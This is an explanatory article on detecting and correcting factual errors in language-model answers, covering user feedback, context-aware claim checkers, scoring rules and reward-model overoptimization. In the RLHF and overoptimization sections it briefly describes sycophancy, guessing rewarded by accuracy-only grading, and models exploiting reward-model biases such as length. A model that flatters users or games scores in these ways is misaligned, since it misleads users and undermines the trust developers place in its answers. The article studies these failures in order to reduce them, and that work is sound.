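# User feedback and context-aware checking for correcting language model output

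## Factual errors, user feedback and output checkers

Assistants such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Their answers are fluent but sometimes false, partly because a likely sentence is not necessarily true. To address this, developers commonly collect user reports of bad answers and run a checker, a program that checks whether some evidence supports a statement. The checker is often a second language model. Together, the two methods can form a feedback loop in which developers gather users' reactions to the model's output, filter them, and use what remains to change later output.

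Both remedies depend on what one counts as an error, and researchers do not agree on that.

### False statements and unsupported statements

A factual error is a statement in a model's output that is false about the world. An unsupported statement is one that the supplied source does not back, whether or not it is true. Researchers have called both "hallucinations".

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for language models, includes an example that shows the difference between factual accuracy and support from a source document. A user supplies a document stating that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, and asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers Paris. This answer contains no factual error, but the document does not support it, and the user was asking about the document. The document would have supported the answer Mars, even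 though the Olympics did not take place there.

In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of labelling criterion matters. They took 900 model answers to general-knowledge questions that came with short reference answers. A person labelled each model answer for factual correctness, and then several language models labelled them too. Under the support criterion, an answer fails if it contains any claim that does not logically follow from the reference. Under the factual correctness criterion, it fails only if it contradicts the reference or makes a specific false claim. A correct answer with an extra true detail that does not follow from the reference is therefore unsupported but factually correct.

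When instructed to check for support in the reference, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 answers from one model that the human annotator had found correct. The number of wrongly flagged answers fell to 40 after the researchers changed the instructions to ask about factual correctness and specified that a detail missing from the reference does not contradict it. Readers therefore need to know which criterion was used to interpret a "hallucination rate". Support is the natural criterion for a contract summary, but it can be badly misleading for a trivia question.

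### Claims, and two senses of "context"

A long answer can mix correct and incorrect statements, so checkers often split it into claims, or single checkable assertions, a step called decomposition. In *WildClaims*, Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues (2025) used two methods to extract 121,905 claims from 3,000 real ChatGPT conversations. Many claims, such as their example "Water is wet", need no checking. By their more cautious estimates, though, between 18% and 51% of the conversations contained at least one claim that did. Such claims also appeared when the user wasn't asking for information. One user asked for a mock lawsuit over a punch in a park, and the draft cited an Ontario statute that does not exist.

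Claims often lose their meaning outside the conversation. For example, "It was released in 2010" can't be checked without the earlier text showing that "it" is the first iPad. Decontextualization means rewriting a claim so that a reader can understand it alone. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), a test set for automatic fact-checkers, instructed annotators to replace pronouns with the entity or event they stood for, and not to split sentences that depended strongly on each other. When GPT-4 decontextualized claims in experiments for *MiniCheck* (2024), a project on efficient checkers, it changed between 11% and 57% of them, depending on the dataset.

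In that usage, "context" means the conversation. Many researchers also use the word for the documents that accompany a question, or for those a checker compares a claim against. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) distinguish linguistic context from evidence documents. They use the linguistic context (the user's prompt and the model's response) to establish what a claim means, and the evidence documents to determine whether it is supported.

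A checker with excellent documents can still fail if it doesn't see the conversation. Gunjal and Durrett give the example of a claim that Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. A checker that has only the name can match the claim to evidence about a different Ann Jansson and accept it. Missing context can also lead a checker to reject a claim wrongly. In a case from *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), a claim about John Smith's attitude to government regulation omits the field it concerned. A search then finds that he opposes regulation in AI or healthcare, and the checker marks the claim false although the original sentence was about a different field.

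A context-aware checker uses the surrounding conversation and text to work out what a statement means before checking it against evidence. A checker that receives only the isolated claim is not context-aware, even if it has many documents as evidence.

### What users send back

Explicit feedback is a signal that a user gives deliberately, and implicit feedback is a signal that developers infer from what the user does or says next. Microsoft makes much the same distinction in its guidance for designers of AI products.

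Explicit feedback varies in how much information it gives developers. A thumbs-down or a two-star rating shows that the user disliked the answer, perhaps only for its tone. Users who file an error report point to what is wrong, and those who write a correction also supply a replacement, which may be wrong itself. Microsoft warns of reporting bias because people with moderate views may not give feedback.

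Users also react in the chat itself, without any form or button. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted these reactions into five categories, which later researchers have adopted. Suppose an assistant has told a user that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1923, the year work on it began, when it actually opened in 1932. The user's next message might fall into any of the five categories.

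| Category | What the user does | Possible message |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase | Makes the same request again | "What year did the bridge open to traffic?" |
| Make aware with correction | Points out the error and explains it or supplies a fix | "No, it opened in 1932." |
| Make aware without correction | Points out the error and adds nothing | "That's wrong." |
| Ask for clarification | Asks for something the answer should have included | "Is that when it opened or when work began?" |
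| Positive | Confirms the answer or thanks the assistant | "Great, thanks." |

Only a correction offers a new date to test, and corrections made up 18 of the 101 cases that Don-Yehiya and colleagues found by hand in a sample of chats. The thanks in the last row are even weaker evidence about the date, because the user thanked the assistant for a wrong answer, presumably without knowing the right one. People also give praise for reasons other than accuracy. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) examined messages that drew positive reactions and found that users tended to praise the model for not refusing an inappropriate request.

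Don-Yehiya and colleagues call these signals explicit because the words are there in the chat, while Liu and colleagues use the same five categories but call them implicit because nobody asked the user for an opinion. Classifying the signals by the user's intent is more useful. A user who writes "That's wrong" or corrects the model means to report an error, so her message is explicit feedback. A user who rephrases a question mostly wants an answer, and the developer has to infer that the previous answer disappointed her. Rephrasing is therefore implicit feedback, as are follow-up questions and thanks.

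Liu and colleagues also separate the polarity of feedback (good or bad) from its content (what was good or bad about it). If a system records "No, it opened in 1932" only as negative feedback, it loses the date the user gave.

### One wrong date through the loop

In an invented example, a user does correct the model, writing "No, it opened in 1932." The example includes the stages that a full feedback loop needs.

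The product has to save her message along with the conversation, since the message alone does not show what "it" is. It also has to recognize the message as a complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried to automate this step in 2024 with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model. The method flagged 134 passages, and 58 of them matched the 101 that a person had marked. Its precision (the share of flagged passages that were genuine) was about 0.43, and its recall (the share of genuine passages that it flagged) was about 0.58.

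The next step is a filter, because some complaints should change the answer only for the person who made them. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, mention a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later objects that it should be vegan. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether each piece of feedback should apply to every future user with the same question, and 47.9% of the feedback passed. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of 165 sampled verdicts. A bridge's opening date is the same for everyone, so the user's report about it should pass the filter.

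The user could still be mistaken, so a context-aware checker rewrites the model's claim as "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1923" and the user's as "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932", then looks for evidence on both. It finds the evidence by retrieval, a search for passages relevant to a question or claim. An assistant can also use retrieval before it answers, by adding the passages to the model's input. Bang and colleagues list this among the ways to improve factual accuracy, though they note that somebody may still have to inspect the results. In the bridge example, the passages give 1923 for the start of work and 1932 for the opening, so the checker accepts the user's date and rejects the model's. If the evidence had supported the model instead, the checker should have rejected the user's report. Without this check, the system would have replaced a correct date with the user's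 wrong one.

The model then revises its answer, using the question, the old answer and the report as input. The level of detail in the report may affect the revision. In their 2026 experiments, Don-Yehiya and colleagues simulated feedback at three levels of detail. For the bridge, these would be "it opened in 1932", "the opening date is wrong" and "your answer is wrong". A good revision corrects the date and keeps the true parts of the answer.

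So far only one user has benefited. Developers can help later users by storing the correction in a database and retrieving it when somebody asks about the bridge again. This doesn't change the model, and it works only if the search finds the correction.

They can also train the model on it. Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with corrected answers, and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. This can also improve or worsen the model's answers on subjects unrelated to the bridge.

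Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's comparisons between answers, rather than a single example answer to copy. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes three steps. Developers train a model to follow requests, use people's preferences to train a reward model that predicts how good people will find an answer, and then adjust the language model towards answers with high predicted scores. Lambert regards the result as largely a matter of style and subtle preference, and calls the reward at best a proxy for the real aim. If people prefer answers that agree with them, this training can reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to put agreeing with or pleasing the user ahead of accuracy.

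Finally, somebody has to retest the system. They should ask the question in a new conversation, because a model repeating "1932" right after the user typed it is weak evidence that the correction worked. The tests should also include other wordings ("How old is the bridge?") and questions about other bridges, in case the change has made previously correct answers wrong.

A simple script can check a date, but for longer answers researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model instructed to score answers or pick the better of two. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges with human labels using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On JudgeBench, where the labels concern objective correctness, kappa ranged from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. Two other judges, Qwen 3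 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave highly repeatable verdicts but strongly favoured answers because of their position in the pair.

### What each kind of study can show

Theoretical work can establish what would follow if users' reports and checkers' verdicts had a given accuracy, but it cannot establish whether they have it. Benchmarks measure a checker's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with human labels on a fixed set of claims. A good score does not show whether a person or model will then correct the answer.

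To measure the effect of a repair, researchers run the same model with and without a correction, a stored note or a round of training, and attribute the difference to that one change. The users in these controlled experiments are often simulated. In part of the 2026 study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, for instance, a model planted the errors and also wrote the complaints about them, so every complaint was about a real error. Researchers also test systems with mistaken or hostile feedback to measure how far it can push them towards a falsehood.

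Studies of deployed products include real users, who have their own errors and motives. These studies seldom have a verified answer to every question, and without a comparison group they cannot separate the effect of feedback from that of a newer model. What company reports count needs particularly careful checking. Higher satisfaction or more completed tasks may be worth having, but neither measures factual accuracy. A satisfaction survey, for example, would count the user who said thanks for "1923" as a success.

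## What flags and checks can tell us, in theory

When a user flags an answer as wrong, the chance that it really is wrong depends on three rates. Let *e* be the share of answers that contain a factual error, *d* the chance that a user flags such an answer, and *f* the chance that a user flags a correct one. A share *ed* of all answers are then wrong and flagged, and a share (1 − *e*)*f* are correct but flagged anyway. This gives the precision of the flags:

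precision = *ed* / (*ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*)

Suppose, for illustration, that *e* is 5%, *d* is 10% and *f* is 0.5%. Out of 10,000 answers, 500 are wrong, and users flag 50 of them. Users also flag 47.5 of the 9,500 correct answers, so precision is 50/97.5, or about 51%.

Users are 20 times as likely to flag a wrong answer as a correct one, but correct answers outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1, so nearly half of the flags are mistaken. A flag multiplies the odds of an error by *d*/*f*, which is 20 here, so odds of 1 to 19 become 20 to 19. If users keep flagging at the same rates, flags become less reliable as the model improves. At an error rate of 1%, precision would be about 17%.

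The flags still help a developer decide which answers to inspect. A reviewer who reads the 97 or so flagged answers will find about 50 errors, against about 5 in a random sample of that size. The flags are much less useful for deciding which answers to trust, because 450 of the roughly 9,900 unflagged answers are wrong. That is an error rate of about 4.5%, compared with 5% for all answers. A developer who saved unflagged answers as good examples would save nearly as many errors as if she had ignored the feedback.

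### Users cannot report what they do not know

The rates *d* and *f* are averages over users who know very different amounts. Someone who has no idea when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened is equally likely to flag "1923" and "1932". For her, *d* equals *f* and the formula reduces to *e*, so her flag leaves the chance of an error at 5%. A user's reaction can't provide information about the truth that the user doesn't have. This is a serious limit, since people often ask about things because they don't know them.

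The value of a user's feedback depends on what she knows when she gives it, which may be more than she knew when the answer arrived. For example, a programmer who runs the suggested code and gets an error message can report a fault she would not have spotted by reading. Feedback on code should therefore be more informative than feedback on dates.

Feedback from more users helps if they know different things. At the rates above, a second, independent flag on the same answer would raise the chance of an error from 51% to about 95%. Users who share a misconception are not independent, and their feedback can be worse than none. Suppose most people are wrong about some question, so they flag only 2% of wrong answers to it but 10% of correct ones. A flag would then lower the chance of an error from 5% to about 1%. Training a reward model on these flags would not help, because the missing information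 isn't in them and has to come from another source, such as documents.

### False alarms add up over a long answer

A checker can use documents, but it also makes mistakes, and the chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of claims it checks. Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, all correct, and the checker wrongly flags 5% of correct claims. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it passes all 20 is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%, so about 64% of such answers get at least one flag. To bring that share down to 5%, the checker could wrongly flag only about 0.26% of correct claims.

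The checker's mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because claims in one answer often concern the same person or event and the checker may compare them all with the same documents. A correct answer with 20 claims still gets one false alarm on average (20 × 5%), but the false alarms are concentrated in fewer answers. In the extreme case, the checker wrongly flags either every claim in a correct answer or none, so 5% of correct answers get 20 flags each and the rest get none.

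In an intermediate case, suppose the checker retrieves pages about the wrong John Smith for 4% of answers and flags every claim in those answers. In the other answers, it flags about 1% of correct claims, independently. The rate per claim is still 5%, but only about 22% of correct answers get a flag. So a developer who wants to know how often users will see a false alarm has to measure the rate per answer as well as per claim.

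A user's flag and a checker's verdict together predict errors better than either does alone. This example assumes a one-claim answer, such as the bridge's opening date, and a checker that flags 80% of false claims and 5% of true ones (real rates vary between checkers and datasets). The chance of an error is 51% given only the user's flag and about 46% given only the checker's. If their mistakes are independent, the chance rises to about 94% when both flag the answer and falls to about 18% when the user flags it but the checker passes it. Much of this gain disappears if the two share a source of error, for example if the user took a wrong date from the same web page that the checker retrieves.

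### Why models state falsehoods in the first place

The error rate *e* depends on how developers train and grade their models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the first stage of training produces errors and that the usual way of grading models then preserves them. It defines a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, which is a kind of factual error. A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment with four commercial models.

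Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining on next-word prediction, the first stage of training, leads to false output even if every sentence in the training text is true. They prove this by linking generating statements to the simpler task of telling valid statements from invalid ones.

Imagine a test in which half of the items are true statements from the training distribution and half are falsehoods, drawn at random from all the plausible ones. A language model can serve as a classifier on this test. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above a cutoff, which is 1 divided by the number of plausible falsehoods. The bound is then:

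share of output that is false ≥ 2 × (share of test items misclassified) − (number of valid statements / number of plausible falsehoods) − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and the total probability the training distribution gives to them.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. If the classifier accepts a falsehood, the model gives that falsehood a probability above the cutoff. The cutoff is at least twice the falsehood's share of the test, so the model produces it at least twice as often as it appears there. If the classifier rejects true statements, those statements lie below the cutoff. A calibrated model gives everything below the cutoff about as much total probability as the training distribution does. The true statements below the cutoff are few and each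 has a low probability, so they account for only a little of that total, and falsehoods make up the rest.

If the model misclassifies 10% of the test items, at least about 20% of its output is false, provided the other two terms are small. One of these terms, the ratio of valid to false statements, is small for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out a birthday it hasn't seen. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen exactly once to estimate how much remains unseen. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version, without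 prompts or "I don't know" answers, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

Later training is supposed to remove these errors. But most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never scores worse than admitting ignorance. OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives the example of a guessed birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Of the ten influential benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave it so little credit that an answer with factual errors could score higher.

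On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers ranks o4-mini higher, even though it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

The same scoring discourages developers from adding checks. In another test, the researchers had GPT-5 answer each question twice and decline whenever it judged the two answers inconsistent. Its wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%, but its correct answers also fell, from 49% to 42%.

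### Scoring with a stated threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose to put the scoring rule in the question itself. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

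which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The table applies the rule to a model that is 80% sure of its answer.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 80% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | "I don't know" |

(The 2025 preprint gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, which is a slip.)

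User feedback can reward guessing in the same way a benchmark can. In the example above, users flag 10% of wrong answers. Suppose they also flag 15% of replies that say "I don't know", because those replies don't help them. A guess is then less likely to be flagged than "I don't know", however unsure the model is, so a developer who picks the model with the fewest flags will favor models that guess.

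### Objections to the argument

Some researchers think grading only partly explains hallucination. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that fundamental limits and flawed data make some hallucination inevitable, and that bad incentives then increase it. Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained. For example, a program would never hallucinate if it answered only questions it could look up in a database or solve with a calculator, and said "I don't know" to the rest.

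That reply is correct, but such a program would be a poor assistant because it would decline almost every question. OpenAI also accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, because models cannot find answers to some questions. The remaining disagreement is about how many questions a useful assistant can decline.

In practice, models may not follow the threshold. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) declined more often as *t* rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

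The results for small open models are worse. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. These models responded to the wording but very little to the stakes. They still barely responded to the threshold when Moon told them the probability that a given answer was correct, so poor self-knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

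However, in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B took both its own confidence and the stated threshold into account but gave its confidence too little weight. A one-point rise in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold.

Training might close the gap, though the record so far is mixed. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), which aims to train one model to follow any stated threshold, describes an earlier failure that researchers blamed on noisy optimization. It also cites an argument that a single model lacks the capacity to follow every threshold at once. To follow the rule, a model would also need a good estimate of its own accuracy. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that the rule provides an incentive but not that estimate.

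Developers can instead apply the threshold outside the model, by estimating the probability that each answer is correct and withholding those that fall below it. Moon found that this filter beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 0.5 when he calibrated the estimates on the test questions themselves. When he calibrated them on one trivia dataset and applied them to another, the filter did worse than the line at 0.75. Developers should therefore recalibrate the filter for each new kind of question.

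Kalai and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Users rarely state a threshold, and "correct, wrong or I don't know" is a crude way to grade a biography with three small mistakes. Their preprint also describes a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones. This mistake can't be detected from the question and answer alone, so it falls outside their definition of an error. A checker would also miss it unless something earlier in the conversation made the meaning clear. The user would notice at once, and her flag would provide information about what she meant that no reference document contains.

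### Optimizing against an imperfect score

Optimizing a model too hard for an imperfect score derived from flags or checker verdicts can make its answers worse, an effect called overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton were the first to measure this effect carefully for reward models, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of people and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They used this model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on most of the results. They optimized a language model against each proxy with reinforcement learning and, separately, with best-of-*n*, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Throughout, they could compare the proxy score with the gold score.

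As the optimization went on, the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let *x* be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's output has moved from where it started. The gold score, counted from zero at the start, then fitted these curves:

best-of-*n*: *x*(α − β*x*)

reinforcement learning: *x*(α − β log *x*)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at a distance of *x* = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose this curve using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

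The fall in the gold score implies a systematic error in the proxy score, because random noise alone would not explain it. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise, the expected gold score would still rise with the proxy score, only more slowly. A reward model may, for instance, learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues had seen models produce very long answers in this way in other experiments.

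Accidental clicks in user feedback mostly waste effort, but a model can learn to exploit a consistent bias, such as the preference for agreeable answers that leads to sycophancy. A checker that consistently passes vague claims would likewise train a model to be vague.

The effect also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve that fits reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences, with GPT-4's judgements used as the ground truth. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how much optimization is safe for a given number of human comparisons.

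Continuing to collect user reactions should work better than training repeatedly on an old batch. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that spreading the same amount of optimization over *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score by β*x* log *k*.

Their experiments also leave out the gap between what people prefer and what is correct. The gold score stands for what people choose, and people may choose an answer that only appears to be right. New comparisons from the same people would correct the reward model's mistakes about their preferences, but not mistakes in the preferences themselves. If they prefer a confident "1923" to an honest "I don't know", even a reward model that predicts their preferences perfectly will score "1923" higher.

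## How a context-aware checker is built

Most checkers for long answers split the answer into claims, look for evidence about each claim, and combine the results. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, trace this "decompose-then-verify" design to FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023. FActScore breaks a text into atomic facts, short sentences that each give one piece of information, and compares them with a source such as Wikipedia. Its score is a simple fraction:

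FActScore = number of supported atomic facts / number of atomic facts

To illustrate each step, suppose a user asks "What did Tom Avery do at the Harwick Museum?" and an assistant replies:

> Tom Avery was an inspired choice. He became director in 2011 and made entry free. He resigned two years later.

The assistant's source is the museum's history page:

1. Tom Avery became director of the museum in 2011.
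2. He made entry free and hired Daniel Reyes as head curator that year.
3. Reyes resigned two years later after a dispute over the budget.
4. The museum opened its east wing in 2015.
5. Avery remained director until 2019, when he retired.

The last sentence of the answer is false, because it was Reyes who resigned in 2013.

### From sentences to claims

Ordinary software can split the answer into its three sentences. The next few steps usually need a language model. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, run them all in a single call for each sentence. The model's input has three parts:

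- the user's question
- a context window of up to two sentences before the target sentence and two after it
- the target sentence

For "He resigned two years later", the window contains the two earlier sentences and nothing after, because the answer ends there.

The model first decides whether the target contains anything that evidence could confirm or refute. "Tom Avery was an inspired choice" is an opinion, so the model returns "No Verifiable Claim" and the checker discards it as a target. The sentence still appears in the window for the other two sentences, where it helps show who "he" is.

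Next, the model resolves references using only the question and the window. "He" is Tom Avery, and "two years later" means 2013. The job he resigned from is director. The museum's name comes from the question because it isn't in the answer. The rewritten sentence is "Tom Avery resigned as director of the Harwick Museum in 2013." If the model can't resolve a reference, it returns "CANNOT BE DECONTEXTUALIZED" instead of guessing.

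The model then records any relationships that the claims must preserve, such as cause, time, negation or attribution. For example, if the answer had included "Critics claimed that he resigned over money", leaving out the critics would present their accusation as fact.

Finally, it extracts the claims. The second sentence of the answer contains two (Avery became director in 2011, and he made entry free), and the third contains one.

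Magomere and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to do these steps. They started with about 13,700 examples written by a much larger model, then used reinforcement learning to reward well-formed claims that led a fixed verifier to the right verdict. They measured the results with macro F1, which averages the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) over the two classes, "supported" and "not supported".

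Across six test settings, their model produced about 8 claims per text and led to a macro F1 of 71.8%. FActScore's method produced about 23 claims per text and scored 65.5%, although two of its six results came from an earlier study with a similar set-up. Many of the extra claims overlapped or were trivial, such as a statement that a certain date is a date.

Splitting a text into too few claims is also a problem. A single broad claim about a long answer may match the evidence in general while one detail is wrong. DyDecomp, a rival system, extracted fewer than two claims per text on average. On long answers from Microsoft Copilot, it recognized 94% of the supported answers but only 8% of the unsupported ones. The model that Magomere and colleagues trained recognized 61% of the supported answers and 50% of the unsupported ones.

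### Copying claims without correcting them

An extractor that is a language model may correct an error while copying it. If an answer gives 1923 as the year the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, the extractor may write 1932 because it learned that date in training. The checker would then approve a claim that isn't in the answer.

Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, try to prevent this in a checker called HallDetect. They prompt the extractor to copy each claim exactly as written, even if the claim seems wrong or contradictory, and not to use outside knowledge. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, withhold the source document from the extractor so that it can't adjust the claims to fit.

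Copying verbatim leaves the pronoun and relative date in "He resigned two years later" unresolved. Oukelmoun and colleagues say that unresolved pronouns are the main bottleneck in HallDetect and lead to false contradictions. They didn't run a version without the verbatim rule, so it is unclear how many silent corrections the rule prevents. A reasonable compromise would be to let the extractor replace only pronouns and relative dates.

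### Finding evidence and testing entailment

The checker now needs evidence for each claim. It can search the document the assistant used or, if there was none, Wikipedia or the web. Magomere and colleagues, for instance, retrieved the top five Wikipedia passages or the top ten Google results, depending on the dataset. The search query is usually the claim itself.

A verifier then tests whether the evidence entails the claim, meaning that if the evidence is true, the claim is too. The verifier may be a general language model or a much smaller classifier. Many verifiers label the evidence as entailing the claim, contradicting it, or doing neither.

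A checker that ignores context searches the history page for "He resigned two years later". The closest match is sentence 3, "Reyes resigned two years later after a dispute over the budget." Because the claim contains "he" instead of Avery's name, the verifier labels it as entailed by the evidence. All three claims pass, and the answer gets a FActScore of 100%.

The context-aware checker searches for "Tom Avery resigned as director of the Harwick Museum in 2013" instead. Sentence 5 contradicts this, because Avery was still director in 2019. Two of the three claims pass, so the score is 67%.

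### Checking a long source in parts and as a whole

The museum's page is short enough to read in one pass. With a long source, a verifier may overlook a single sentence that contradicts the claim, so checkers often divide the source into chunks. But then the evidence can lose its context too. Sentence 2 of the history page says that "he" hired Reyes "that year", and a chunk that starts there doesn't identify the man or the year.

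Yu and colleagues' RT4CHART checks each claim in two passes. The first pass compares the claim with overlapping chunks of the source, by default 25 sentences long with 10 sentences shared between neighbours. If any chunk contradicts the claim, the provisional label is "contradicted". If none does but at least one supports it, the label is "entailed". A claim with neither is "baseless". In the second pass, the verifier reads the whole source and can overturn the provisional label. It gets the most relevant chunk as a hint only if the first pass found support or a contradiction.

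In the worked example, an answer includes the claim that verified new users can extend a free trial once by seven days. One sentence of the source limits extensions to the free-trial plan, another limits them to new users who have verified their identity, and a later sentence gives the length of the extension. When the source is split into two-sentence chunks, no chunk contains all three facts, so the first pass labels the claim baseless. The second pass combines the facts and labels the claim entailed.

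The second pass improved F1 for detecting unsupported answers on only one of two datasets. F1 rose from 0.740 to 0.776 on a set of 408 answers, but stayed at 0.845 on a larger set of 2,675 because a gain in recall was offset by a loss of precision. Recall rose on both sets, so the second pass must have caught errors that the first pass missed. The worked example shows only the second pass clearing a claim that the first had wrongly flagged.

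HallDetect divides the source at several scales instead. Oukelmoun and colleagues split it into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, which gives at most 31 chunks, and run a small entailment classifier on every pairing of claim and chunk. Each claim then gets the score

claim score = highest probability of entailment − highest probability of contradiction

where the two probabilities may come from different chunks. In their illustration, an answer says that a mayor opposed a rail project, but the source quotes her praising it. The best support found anywhere is 0.18 and the strongest contradiction is 0.86, so the claim scores −0.68.

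### Combining the verdicts

A developer who wants one verdict on the whole answer needs a rule for combining the verdicts on its claims. Yu and colleagues flag an answer if even one claim is contradicted or baseless. That suits a contract summary, where one wrong clause can matter a great deal, but a long answer is more likely to be flagged by mistake because a false alarm on any claim is enough. FActScore instead reports the fraction of claims that are supported, so a 20-claim biography with one serious error still scores 95%.

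Some rules fall in between. For whole answers, Magomere and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the verifier's scores and accept the answer if the result exceeds 0.5. Suppose the verifier gives Avery's three claims scores of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.05. The ordinary average is 0.66, which would pass. The harmonic mean gives much more weight to low scores, so it is about 0.14 and the checker flags the answer.

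HallDetect uses a geometric mean, which also gives more weight to low scores, and flags the answer if any claim scores zero or less. On a set of news summaries, it caught between 96% and 100% of the unfaithful ones, but only 58% to 64% of its flags were correct. The same classifier applied to whole documents and whole summaries caught 52% of the unfaithful ones, and 83% of its flags were correct. On summaries of dialogue, only about a fifth of HallDetect's flags were correct. A reviewer might accept that many false alarms, but an assistant that rewrote every flagged answer would often change good ones.

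### Abstaining when the checker is unsure

Many verifiers output the probability that a claim is supported. With a single cutoff at 50%, the checker accepts a claim at 51%, even though the verifier is almost undecided. A developer can instead have the checker send uncertain claims to a person, for instance by accepting only claims above 90% and rejecting only those below 10%. As with the filters that Moon tested on answers, the probabilities have to be calibrated for the kind of claim being checked.

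The probability should also account for uncertainty about what the claim means. Suppose the answer had said "He became director in 2011 and opened the east wing in 2012. He resigned two years later." "Two years later" could mean 2013 or 2014. Suppose the checker assigns a 70% probability that 2013 is the intended year and a 95% probability that the evidence supports 2013, and the evidence rules out 2014. The probability that the intended claim is supported is 0.7 × 0.95, or about 67%, so the checker should abstain.

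A checker that rewrites the claim before verifying it can easily miss ambiguity in the original. If the rewriting step produces "Avery resigned in 2013", the verifier receives an unambiguous sentence and reports 95% confidence, even though the year was uncertain. The checker therefore has to abstain at the rewriting step or pass the uncertainty on to the verifier.

Abstaining also complicates the score. If two claims pass and the checker abstains on a third, the answer could score 2/2 or 2/3. Leaving the third claim out rewards vague writing, while counting it as unsupported penalizes the assistant for the checker's uncertainty. Reporting the number of unchecked claims separately is better.

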